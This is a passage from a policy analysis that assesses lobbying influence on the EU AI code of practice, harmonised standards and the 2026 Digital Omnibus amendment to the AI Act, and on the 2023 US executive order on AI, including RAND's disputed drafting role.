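The first draft had signatories "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", without defining "sufficient". The second draft limited this to particular risks. A company would not need outside assessors if it could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market and it had the expertise to do the assessment itself. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could also rely on its own staff and explain why.

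The experts published their reasons for keeping the duty but specifying when it applied. Model providers had told them that there were few qualified assessors, that the work might be onerous, and that the rule could become a system of prior approval. Other participants insisted on mandatory testing. The experts also made clear that companies could disagree with their assessors and did not have to submit the results until release.

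The drafters' account is good evidence that the providers' objections affected the text, because it records who wanted what and how the drafters responded, which is rare. But the first draft had already asked when outside assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary", which suggests that the experts expected to add limits anyway. The evidence that providers narrowed the duty is therefore moderate.

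The third draft still required outside assessment. techUK (2025), a British trade association, told its members that companies would need independent experts to evaluate these models. The unsigned paper in the German register recommended that the code encourage such assessments instead of requiring them. It relied on Recital 114, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act that allows internal or external testing.

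The final text did not adopt this. Signatories must have independent external evaluators assess a model unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks are already acceptable, or they have searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The paper had also proposed that the code consider only models, not the systems built from them. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), however, providers should take foreseeable system designs and software into account.

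Supporters of mandatory testing won their main demand, though companies secured exceptions on outside evaluation. The voluntary code includes part of what the Future of Life Institute had sought and lawmakers had refused to put in the Act. Nobody can say how much the institute influenced this outcome, because many others were asking for the same thing and some of the drafters worked in the same field as the institute.

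### Did companies have privileged access?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl alleged that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, which the other 350 or so organisations could not attend. Nearly half of the companies invited were American. In the working groups, the other organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool, voted on each other's questions and could not unmute themselves. The Commission had promised to give everyone minutes of the provider workshops, but participants told the two groups that they never received them.

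Civil-society organisations got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials had by then told them that "there would only be minor changes possible". Reporters Without Borders walked out of the process. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, although their presence made the process look more legitimate.

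The investigation also looked at the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with several model providers, had bought the second firm. The third consultant was CEPS, a think tank whose paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a problem. The two watchdogs took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

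The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025), said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own invitation, which had offered providers separate workshops "in addition to their Plenary participation". The invitation gave a better defence, that providers are the ones who have to follow the code. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers, which was true by headcount.

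Before the watchdogs published, the chairs had written in the second draft that they were trying to make the process "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and that they were short of time. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, took a similar view in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He judged that the drafts were becoming more specific while reducing both "overreach and under-reach", and that the feedback process was working reasonably well despite an "insane schedule".

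The evidence for unequal access is strong because the Commission itself announced the separate workshops. Whether that access weakened the code depends on the subject. The companies lost the main argument on outside evaluation but seem to have done better on copyright. The second draft called for providers to carry out due diligence on the copyright status of third-party datasets. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof, and the third draft called only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". An anonymous non-profit participant said that industry's resistance on outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

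The complaints continued after the third draft. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

### Meta's charge of overreach, and who signed

Meta had the opposite complaint. It called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU, in a confidential paper that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. Google and Microsoft also argued that the code went beyond the Act. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code.

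The Commission responded partly with reassurance. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden". The chairs defended outside assessment as consistent with their reading of Recital 114. The companies had a reasonable case on that provision, because it doesn't favor external testing over internal testing. But signing the code is voluntary, which weakens the charge of "overreach".

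The Commission published the final text of the code on 10 July 2025. A day later, Meta, Google and OpenAI had not decided whether to sign, according to Agence Europe. Google and OpenAI later signed, but Meta announced in July that it would not, again saying that the code went beyond the Act.

By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the full code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had opposed binding rules for models in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. No large Chinese developer, such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, was on the list.

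Signing also gives companies continuing contact with the regulator through a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Civil-society organisations cannot sign the code, so they need another way to reach the regulator.

### The standards committee

Providers of high-risk systems can use technical standards to comply with the Act, much as providers of models can use the code. A European standards body writes a harmonised standard at the Commission's request. These standards carry more legal weight than the code because a provider that follows them is presumed to comply. Providers may use other methods, but must then persuade an authority that those methods are good enough. Most will probably follow the standard, so a sentence in it about testing for bias could affect hiring software more than the article of the Act it implements.

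CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, write these standards in a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which they set up in 2021. Its members, national bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, send delegations and nominate the experts who draft the text in working groups. Many of the experts work for technology companies or consultancies, which pay for their time.

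EU law guarantees some outside interests a place in standards work. ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation can take part and comment, and the EU helps to fund such organisations. But only the national standards bodies vote on a finished draft. To influence that vote, a small rights group usually has to join its national body, get onto the national committee for AI, and persuade the other members, most of whom will be from industry, to adopt its view as the country's position.

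Fees vary by country, but staff time costs more. If a specialist costs a charity €70,000 a year and spends one day a week on standards, that work costs €14,000 a year, or €70,000 over the five years between the committee's creation and its first finished AI Act standard in October 2026, before fees or travel. One day a week is also too little to follow several working groups that meet in parallel, whereas a large company can send a different engineer to each. This is why Iwańska and colleagues asked funders to pay for coordination on standards and to match technical experts with organisations that have none.

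Rights groups have a particular reason to care about a standard on risk management, because it has to turn the Act's undefined "acceptable" risk into a procedure. Deciding how much discrimination to tolerate in a hiring tool, for example, is partly a moral and legal matter, but the people deciding are mostly there for their technical knowledge.

The standards work ran late, which lawmakers later gave as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to catch up by letting small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts and by skipping the final vote where a first one had gone well. This saved months, but skipping the vote removed a stage at which an outside group could still have asked its national body to object.

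### The Advisory Forum and the Scientific Panel

Neither of the Act's two formal bodies for outsiders can make binding decisions. One of them, the Advisory Forum, can write opinions and recommendations for the Commission and the AI Board of member states' representatives. The Commission must also consult the Forum when preparing a request for standards, which gives its civil-society members some say over what JTC 21 is asked to do, even if they can't afford to attend JTC 21's meetings.

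The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it chooses the Forum's members. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency, and three standards bodies, including CEN and CENELEC. Only the Fundamental Rights Agency has to have expertise in rights. Before any appointments, Access Now, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Iwańska's own organisation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, pressed the Commission on how it would choose members. Iwańska and colleagues wanted civil society to have as many seats as other groups. They also wanted a definition of "civil society" that excluded organisations funded mainly by technology companies, as well as "longtermist" organisations, which give great weight to the far future. Such a definition might have excluded some of the groups that had pushed hardest for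 rules on general-purpose models.

The Scientific Panel has up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. The Commission chooses them for their scientific or technical expertise. The panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models and helps national authorities when they ask. Its main power is to issue qualified alerts, including about concrete risks across the EU. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert.

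As of late 2026, there is not yet good evidence that either the Forum or the panel has changed how the Commission applies the Act. Good evidence of the Forum's influence would be a published opinion followed by a change in a standards request or a guideline. The panel's influence should be easier to trace, because each alert is dated and concerns a named model, so it would be possible to check whether the Commission acted on it.

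## The 2026 amendment of the EU AI Act

On 19 November 2025, while experts were still writing the standards for high-risk systems, the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the EU, an omnibus is a bill that amends existing laws, usually with the stated aim of simplifying them. The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, so lawmakers had less than nine months to postpone them.

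Rights groups had criticised the Act's safeguards as too weak in 2024, but the bill left them having to defend those same safeguards. This also makes their influence harder to detect. When a group gets a new clause added, the wording may show its influence, but when an old clause survives, lawmakers might have kept it anyway.

### How the Commission prepared the bill

In its memorandum on the bill, the European Commission explained that the standards were late, that member states had been slow to name the authorities that would enforce the Act, and that companies lacked guidance. It argued that these delays could significantly raise the cost of compliance and slow innovation.

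The Commission had first asked about simplification in the spring of 2025, as part of three consultations on other subjects, which drew 718 responses. A call for evidence on its plans for digital law as a whole, open from 16 September to 14 October, drew another 513, and a separate panel of small businesses added 106. Officials also held many private meetings and a "reality check", at which participants described problems they had faced in applying the Act.

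The call for evidence was the only public consultation that covered the whole initiative. It lasted four weeks, which is the normal length, and the Commission published the bill 36 days after it closed. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing by Parliament's research service, describes the consultations as "quite brief". Several business representatives asked for the high-risk rules to be delayed, while non-profits and citizens saw no need for a delay. Small businesses mostly wanted guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

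The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) complained in its *AI Omnibus* (2026) that the Commission had mainly invited companies to the reality checks. It also pointed out that by May 2026 the Commission had still not set up the Advisory Forum, the Act's own channel for outside advice. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint assessment by nine organisations that European Digital Rights (EDRi) coordinated, makes the same complaint. ECNL was one of the nine, so the two documents amount to one account from an interested party.

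The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment. It called the amendments "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options to meaningfully compare. Instead, it published a staff paper on costs and stakeholders' views. Niestadt notes that the Commission's own rules require an assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options, and that only two months earlier Parliament had asked for one with every proposal.

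The Commission had proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards or other tools were ready, but both the Council and Parliament replaced this with fixed dates. The Commission's argument looks weak in hindsight, though each option has different drawbacks for companies and for the people the rules protect.

Niestadt reports estimated savings of up to €429.5 million a year, while the Commission's memorandum gives a range of about €297 million to €433 million. More than half of the upper figure, €222.75 million, was supposed to come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI. Lawmakers kept a weaker version of that duty, so the real savings are probably smaller. The later start for high-risk rules would save between €68 million and €204 million, but only for as long as the rules are postponed.

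Some independent experts supported parts of the bill. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timeline reasonable. But the researcher Kamrul Faisal thought the bill risked weakening the safeguards EU law had established.

### From bill to law in seven months

The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026 under the Cypriot presidency. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, led the work in Parliament. Their committees adopted a joint report on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, and the full Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March.

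Trilogue negotiators had expected to finish in late April. According to the legal news site Mondaq, a disagreement over Annex I, the list of product-safety laws, delayed them. They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

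The table follows six provisions through the process. Niestadt's briefing is the main source for the requests and the March positions. The telecoms associations are Connect Europe and GSMA. BEUC is the European consumer organisation, and CCIA Europe is a technology trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. The data-protection authorities are the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

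| Provision | Commission, November 2025 | Who asked for what | Council, March 2026 | Parliament's committees, March 2026 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of self-exempted systems | Abolish it | Rights groups, BEUC and data-protection authorities: keep it. Telecoms associations: abolish it | Keep a simpler version | Keep a simpler version | Kept, with less public information |
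| Start of the high-risk duties | After standards or other tools are ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028 | Rights groups: no delay. Data-protection authorities: as little delay as possible. CCIA Europe: fixed dates. Telecoms associations: a year after the standards | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Same fixed dates | Same fixed dates |
| AI literacy | Governments and the Commission encourage it, with no duty on companies | BEUC and data-protection authorities: keep the companies' duty. Telecoms associations: accept the change | Broadly as proposed | Companies support their staff's learning | Companies support their staff's learning but guarantee no particular level |
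| Sensitive data for bias testing | Allow it for all systems and models | Rights groups and BEUC: do not extend it. Data-protection authorities: strict limits. CCIA Europe: allow it | Allow it for all, if strictly necessary | Reworded conditions | Allowed for all, if strictly necessary |
| Machinery | No change to the Act, but guidelines on how it fits with machinery law | Digital-rights groups: leave Annex I alone. Business associations: regulate AI in products through product laws | Guidance on how the Act fits with product laws | Lighter rules for AI in products that have their own safety laws | Machinery leaves the Act's direct high-risk regime |
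| Ban on "nudifier" tools | None | Rights groups: use the Act's regular review of bans instead, and draft narrowly | Add a ban | Add a ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

### The dispute over registration

Providers that use the Article 6(3) exemption to decide for themselves that a system is not high-risk must list it in a public database. The Commission proposed to abolish this duty, though providers would still have to show the authorities their reasoning on request.

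Access Now published an open letter against the plan on 10 February 2026. The signatories of Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* were 52 organisations and eight individuals, including BEUC, trade unions and Norway's equality ombud, which is a public authority. They made three arguments:

- Authorities would not know how many companies had exempted themselves. They could not see, for example, that one country had 3,000 exemptions and another only six.
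- Companies would have an incentive to avoid the rules, and those that did so could undercut more responsible competitors.
- The public would not know which providers had claimed the exemption, so the people affected could not challenge it.

The Commission's defence was that authorities could still ask for a provider's reasoning but, as EDRi later noted, an authority would not necessarily know which providers to ask.

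The signatories also used the Commission's own figures to argue that the savings did not justify abolishing the registration duty. Commission staff had estimated that registration takes at most two and a half hours on average and costs a company €100. Even if 10,000 companies exempted themselves, abolishing the duty would save them only €1 million in total, about 0.2 per cent of the upper estimate for the whole bill.

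A month after the letter, the Council put a simplified registration duty back into the bill, and Parliament's committees did the same five days later. The final law keeps the duty but drops the summary of reasons and the list of countries from the database entry. Its preamble calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" and says the cuts make it more proportionate.

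ECNL wrote that civil society had "been successful in stopping" the Commission's most dangerous proposal. The timing allows for that, and the signatories had sent the letter to the people who would decide. But others had made the same request:

- The data-protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep registration in a joint opinion on 20 January, three weeks before the letter, according to the National Law Review. The Commission had formally consulted them on the bill, so their advice had an official route into the process.
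- The Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted the duty restored.
- The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, said that a provider's decision to exempt itself should not remain purely internal. It wanted providers to register such decisions or notify the authorities where necessary. It adopted this opinion on 18 March, five days after the Council had settled its position, so the opinion cannot have caused the Council's change.

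The result looks more like a compromise between a Commission that wanted less paperwork and lawmakers who wanted some public record than an attempt to follow the letter. The signatories had asked lawmakers to reject the deletion outright and restore the old duty. Their first argument was about comparing countries, yet lawmakers removed the list of countries from the entry.

There is moderate evidence that outside opposition as a whole saved the registration duty, but only weak evidence that the civil-society letter was decisive, so the fairest description is a joint effort. EDRi described the campaign more carefully than ECNL, writing that civil society had pushed hard "together with many partners". The Cypriot presidency's drafts could clarify the letter's role. The presidency circulated its second draft on 18 February, eight days after the letter. If the first draft had already restored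 registration before 10 February, the letter can't have prompted the change, though it may have helped to defend it.

### The fixed dates and CCIA Europe

Under the Commission's plan, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and the duties for products under Annex I would have begun twelve months after. Without that confirmation, the duties would have begun on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

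CCIA Europe asked for those two dates to be fixed, and the final law fixes them, which counts as a perfect score on preference attainment. But both dates were already in the Commission's bill as final deadlines. The only distinctive part of the association's request was to remove the condition, and several governments wanted that too.

In the Council of the EU's compilation of comments on the second draft, Denmark welcomed the presidency's "decision to propose definitive deadlines", and Ireland called fixed and predictable extensions "essential" for legal certainty. The presidency had therefore adopted the idea by 18 February. Niestadt does not date CCIA Europe's paper, so it is unclear whether the association asked before or after that.

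Businesses were also divided. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates tied to the standards and official guidance, and the telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards. The final law did neither. The Commission had also proposed giving existing AI tools six more months to start marking their output as synthetic. CCIA Europe asked for a year, Parliament's committees wanted three months, and the final law allows four.

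The evidence that CCIA Europe caused the fixed dates is weak. Governments had their own reason to want certainty, and negotiators faced a deadline that made a simple rule attractive.

The fixed dates helped companies, whoever was responsible for them, because they are the latest dates possible under the Commission's plan. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun in July 2027. Under the final law they begin five months later, even if every standard is finished early. The data-protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep delays to a minimum and to consider whether some duties, such as those on transparency, could start on time (EDPB and EDPS (2026)).

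### Machinery and the role of Germany

The Commission's bill did not change machinery's place in the Act. On 12 March 2026 several business organisations asked the EU to regulate AI in products through the safety laws for those products, and warned of overlapping and conflicting duties. The Council agreed its position a day later and only asked the Commission for guidance. Parliament's committees went further and proposed lighter rules for AI in products that already had their own safety laws.

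About thirty digital-rights organisations objected to the changes in a letter to several commissioners and the Cypriot presidency on 8 April. According to Agence Europe's *Thirty European organisations call for Annex I of AI Act*, they warned that the changes would call into question "fundamental elements" of a carefully balanced law. The final law moves only machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. Toys, medical devices and other products remain in it, though the Commission can relax some of the duties that apply to them.

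EDRi attributes the change to "intense pressure" from industry, the German government and sympathetic politicians in both institutions. It says pressure from Berlin helped shift the debate towards the outcome industry wanted. EDRi opposed the change, but other facts fit its account. The talks stalled over Annex I, the business organisations made their request before the deal, and Germany had a direct route to the negotiators because it sits in the Council.

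This is moderate evidence that industry and Germany together helped bring about the change. But the change may have come mainly from Parliament, which had asked for more than the Council did in March. In that case, Germany's main role may have been to get other governments to accept part of what Parliament wanted. Germany had sent the Council a position paper on 23 October 2025, before the Commission published the bill, and written comments in January. Those papers should show whether Germany wanted machinery moved from the start.

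As a member state, Germany helps make EU law, unlike a charity or a trade association. To credit an outside group with the change, we would need to know who persuaded the German government, which may have needed little persuading because the country has a large machinery industry. The evidence that any particular company or association caused the change is weak.

The rights groups' letter may have helped confine the damage to one sector, but the evidence for this is also weak, because the Council had shown little interest in a wider change before the groups wrote it.

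### Bias testing, literacy and the new ban

The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to test for bias where strictly necessary. The Commission wanted to extend this permission to all systems and models and relax the condition. Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* describes the extension as a central concern of the data-protection authorities, who asked lawmakers to keep the "strictly necessary" test.

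The presidency's draft of 18 February restored that test, less than a month after the authorities' opinion, and the final law kept it. The authorities' specific request through a formal channel is moderate evidence that they influenced this. But the doctors had asked for the same thing, and the wording came from the original Act, so the drafters could have restored it on their own. The extension itself passed despite opposition from the rights groups and BEUC.

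On AI literacy, the data-protection authorities said any new duty on governments "should complement, not replace" the duty on companies. Estonia similarly suggested in the Council that governments and the Commission should help companies, especially small ones, meet the duty rather than take it over. The final law follows this structure, but the duty on companies is weaker than the one the authorities were defending. Companies must take measures to support their staff's learning, and governments and the Commission must help them, "in particular SMEs". Parliament's committees had proposed much the same in March, so the similarity doesn't show whose proposal prevailed.

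The ban on "nudifier" tools, which create sexual images of real people without their consent, followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Spain proposed the ban in the Council, and Ireland, Belgium and Slovenia supported its aim. Finland objected that new bans would slow the bill down and leave companies less time to prepare. Belgium also did not want the ban to delay the rest of the bill. Within four months of the Commission's proposal for the bill, both the Council and Parliament's committees had adopted versions of the ban.

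A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Users break the ban only if they make such images on purpose.

EDRi agreed that the harm was severe but criticised the method. The Act already required the Commission to review the list of bans every year, and lawmakers could have used that process to consult the people affected. EDRi feared that companies would filter too much, harming sex workers and restricting sexual-health information. It also didn't want developers to be liable merely because someone could misuse a general-purpose system. The "reasonable steps" test partly addresses that last concern. The scandal explains the ban better than any campaign does.

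### The rights groups' assessment

The nine organisations published their joint assessment in June, shortly before Parliament's final vote. They urged members to reject the law, which they called "a rollback of AI safeguards before they even apply". Only 57 members voted against it, though 174 abstained.

They welcomed the survival of registration, though they said it was "still not to be celebrated", and the decision to keep requiring deployers to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments. Both EDRi and ECNL say that industry had pressed lawmakers to remove or replace these assessments, though neither names a company. Niestadt's list of the Commission's main changes does not include their removal, so the groups seem to have been defending a duty that the Commission had not originally proposed to remove. The final law lets deployers reuse parts of their data-protection assessments.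 ECNL had recommended this, but the nine organisations worried that some deployers would treat the data-protection assessments as a substitute for the fundamental rights ones.

Their other objections concerned less prominent changes:

- The law extends concessions for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. The groups argued that a company's size says little about the danger of its product, since a firm with a few hundred employees can sell surveillance tools.
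- Equality bodies and similar authorities must now request documents under the Act through the market regulator. The groups expected this to slow down their investigations, although the law preserves any powers these bodies have under other legislation.
- The narrower definition of a safety component gives companies room to present a system as an efficiency tool even if it affects workers.

The groups also had a wider worry about precedent, arguing that companies had learned they could reopen a safeguard after losing the original fight over it and before it applied. The registration duty partly fits that description, because the 2024 negotiators had added it as a counterweight to the exemption. But most lawmakers refused to abolish it, and companies did not get everything they asked for on dates or product laws. The groups also had a reason to describe the result bleakly, since they were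 trying to defeat the law and expected more bills like it.

One of those bills was already under negotiation. It was a companion proposal on data protection that the Commission had published on the same day, and ECNL considered it the bigger threat. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data to information that the company holding it can link to a person. The AI Act relies on data-protection law to define profiling, and systems that profile people cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption. A company that could claim its data was not personal could also claim that its system did no profiling, and so escape the high-risk duties without any further change to the AI Act.

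## The 2023 US executive order on AI

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, while EU negotiators were still arguing over general-purpose models. The order gave federal agencies dozens of tasks, on subjects from visas to patents. Most of the outside advice concerned section 4, on the security risks of powerful models, and section 10, on the government's own use of AI. Security think tanks concentrated on section 4 and civil-rights groups on section 10.

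### What the order required

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls the models covered by section 4 "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons, automating cyber attacks or evading human control. The order told the Commerce Department to make companies that were developing such models, or intended to, report:

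- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they kept them secure
- the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, and what the company had done about any dangers they revealed

Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster would take about 12 days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach 10²⁶ operations.

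The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to report their test results, but section 4 set no standard for a model to pass and gave no official the power to stop its release.

Section 10 gave the White House Office of Management and Budget 150 days to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. The guidance would require each agency to have a chief AI officer and to follow minimum practices wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The order suggested practices such as checking data quality, reducing discrimination, telling people when AI was used and having a human reconsider adverse decisions. It left national-security systems to a separate memorandum.

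### From the Blueprint to section 10

Under the order, these practices derive from a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House science office published in October 2022. The Blueprint sets out five nonbinding principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives.

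Outside groups had plenty of access to the office while it wrote the Blueprint. The White House's *Listening to the American People* describes six panels that the office co-hosted with non-profits, including the Center for American Progress and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). The office also received 130 responses to a request for information on biometrics, from companies such as Microsoft and Palantir as well as rights groups. Academics also worked inside the office, including the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who spent 15 months there as an adviser. In *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, Hendrix introduced him as someone whose thinking had largely gone into the document.

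At a panel on jobs, schools and housing, speakers called for a right to opt out of automated systems and have a person handle the case instead. This became the Blueprint's fifth principle, then the order's practice of "human consideration", and finally an opt-out in OMB's guidance. The White House wrote the panel summary, so the finished Blueprint may have influenced its wording.

In 2023 the groups campaigned to make the Blueprint binding. Nine of them, led by the Center for American Progress (2023), wrote to Biden on 3 August. A wider coalition repeated the demand in a 5 September letter published by CDT (2023). Axios' *Biden pressured to make AI Bill of Rights binding policy* (2023) reported that more than 60 organisations signed it. In October members of Congress made the same request in a letter released by Senator Markey's office. Axios' *The coming clash over AI executive orders* (2023)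 reported that industry groups disagreed about the idea.

The table compares the August letter with the order.

| Request | Executive order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make the Blueprint binding on all federal agencies | Minimum practices, partly derived from the Blueprint, for uses that affect rights or safety | Partly granted |
| Bind contractors and recipients of federal grants too | Recommendations on AI that agencies buy, and nothing on grants in section 10 | Mostly refused |
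| No exemption for police or national security | No exemption for police in section 10, but separate treatment for national-security systems | Partly granted |
| A body to coordinate the agencies | A council of agencies chaired by OMB | Granted |
| Fuller public lists of agencies' AI uses | Yearly instructions, with more reporting on how agencies manage risks | Mostly granted |

The Blueprint clearly influenced section 10, because the order names it as a source. There is moderate evidence that civil-society groups and academics influenced the order through the Blueprint, since they had a known way to reach its writers and at least one of their ideas survived every stage. The evidence that the 2023 letters influenced the order is weak, because they asked the White House to enforce its own Blueprint, and it had announced in May that OMB would write guidance for agencies.

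### RAND's part in section 4

On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee. RAND is a non-profit research organisation that runs four research centres for the US government, and Alstott had previously worked on technology and security at the White House. In his testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he made six recommendations.

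In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, that the order "captures all six", but a comparison of the texts doesn't support that claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | Executive order |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above a higher threshold; cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models |
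| Developers must follow security procedures, perhaps above 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report what security they have |
| Independent assessment, with power to hold back unsafe models | Developers report their own test results |
| A safe harbour in which companies and government share safety problems | None in section 4 |
| Identity checks on customers of gene-synthesis companies | A framework to encourage companies to screen customers |
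| Mandatory screening of synthetic genetic material above a certain length | A framework to encourage screening, which federally funded researchers' suppliers must follow |

The order took up five of the six subjects, mostly in a weaker form. The closest match is the figure of 10²⁶, which Alstott described as several times larger than that of any earlier AI system. But the testimony can't show who thought of it first. If RAND was already helping the White House by September, Alstott may have been repeating a number from a shared draft.

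Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft the executive order. Cruz's letter summarises the article as reporting that Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz also says that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) also summarises Politico's findings.

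RAND acknowledges that it helped with the order but disputes how much. A spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, RAND said in 2025 that Matheny had played no role in the order, but that its researchers had provided technical expertise when asked. Neither Cruz nor RAND is a neutral source. Cruz's letter treats the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, while RAND was answering an accusation and had reason to play down its role.

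This is moderate evidence that RAND influenced section 4. RAND had a direct route to the drafters, and the 10²⁶ threshold is a distinctive match. The main rival explanation is that officials had already decided what they wanted and asked RAND for help with the technical details. In July the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on managing risks. Another security think tank, the Center for a New American Security, was advising the White House on frontier models that month, and its *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023) covered risk assessments and evaluations around a model's release. RAND's drafts would show which sentences came from whom, but White House records from the Biden years will generally stay closed until at least 2030.

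### The dispute over funded experts

Much of the controversy was about who paid for this expertise. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Open Philanthropy says Matheny could decide how to spend the money, and that he put it towards a technology-policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and research for policymakers. Cruz says the foundation gave RAND $16 million that year. The October gift came in the month the order was signed, so it probably didn't pay for the drafting, but a gift in April could have.

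Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND had ties to those companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Matheny sat on the trust that oversees Anthropic. But the order aimed its reporting duty at the largest developers, and Alstott had publicly asked for stricter treatment of them than they got. Large companies might still prefer rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

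In October 2023, two weeks before the order was signed, Lazzaro (2023) described an earlier Politico report that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows at congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the fellowship, training people with technical expertise and helping them find placements for a year or two, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. Matheny sat on Horizon's board, according to Cruz's letter.

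The AI researcher Deborah Raji feared that this network would push for a licensing system that only a few large companies could afford to comply with. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was separate from the foundation and that the foundation had no say in how Horizon screened, trained or placed fellows. The New American, a partisan magazine, reported both views in *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*. The executive order did not set up a licensing system for AI models.

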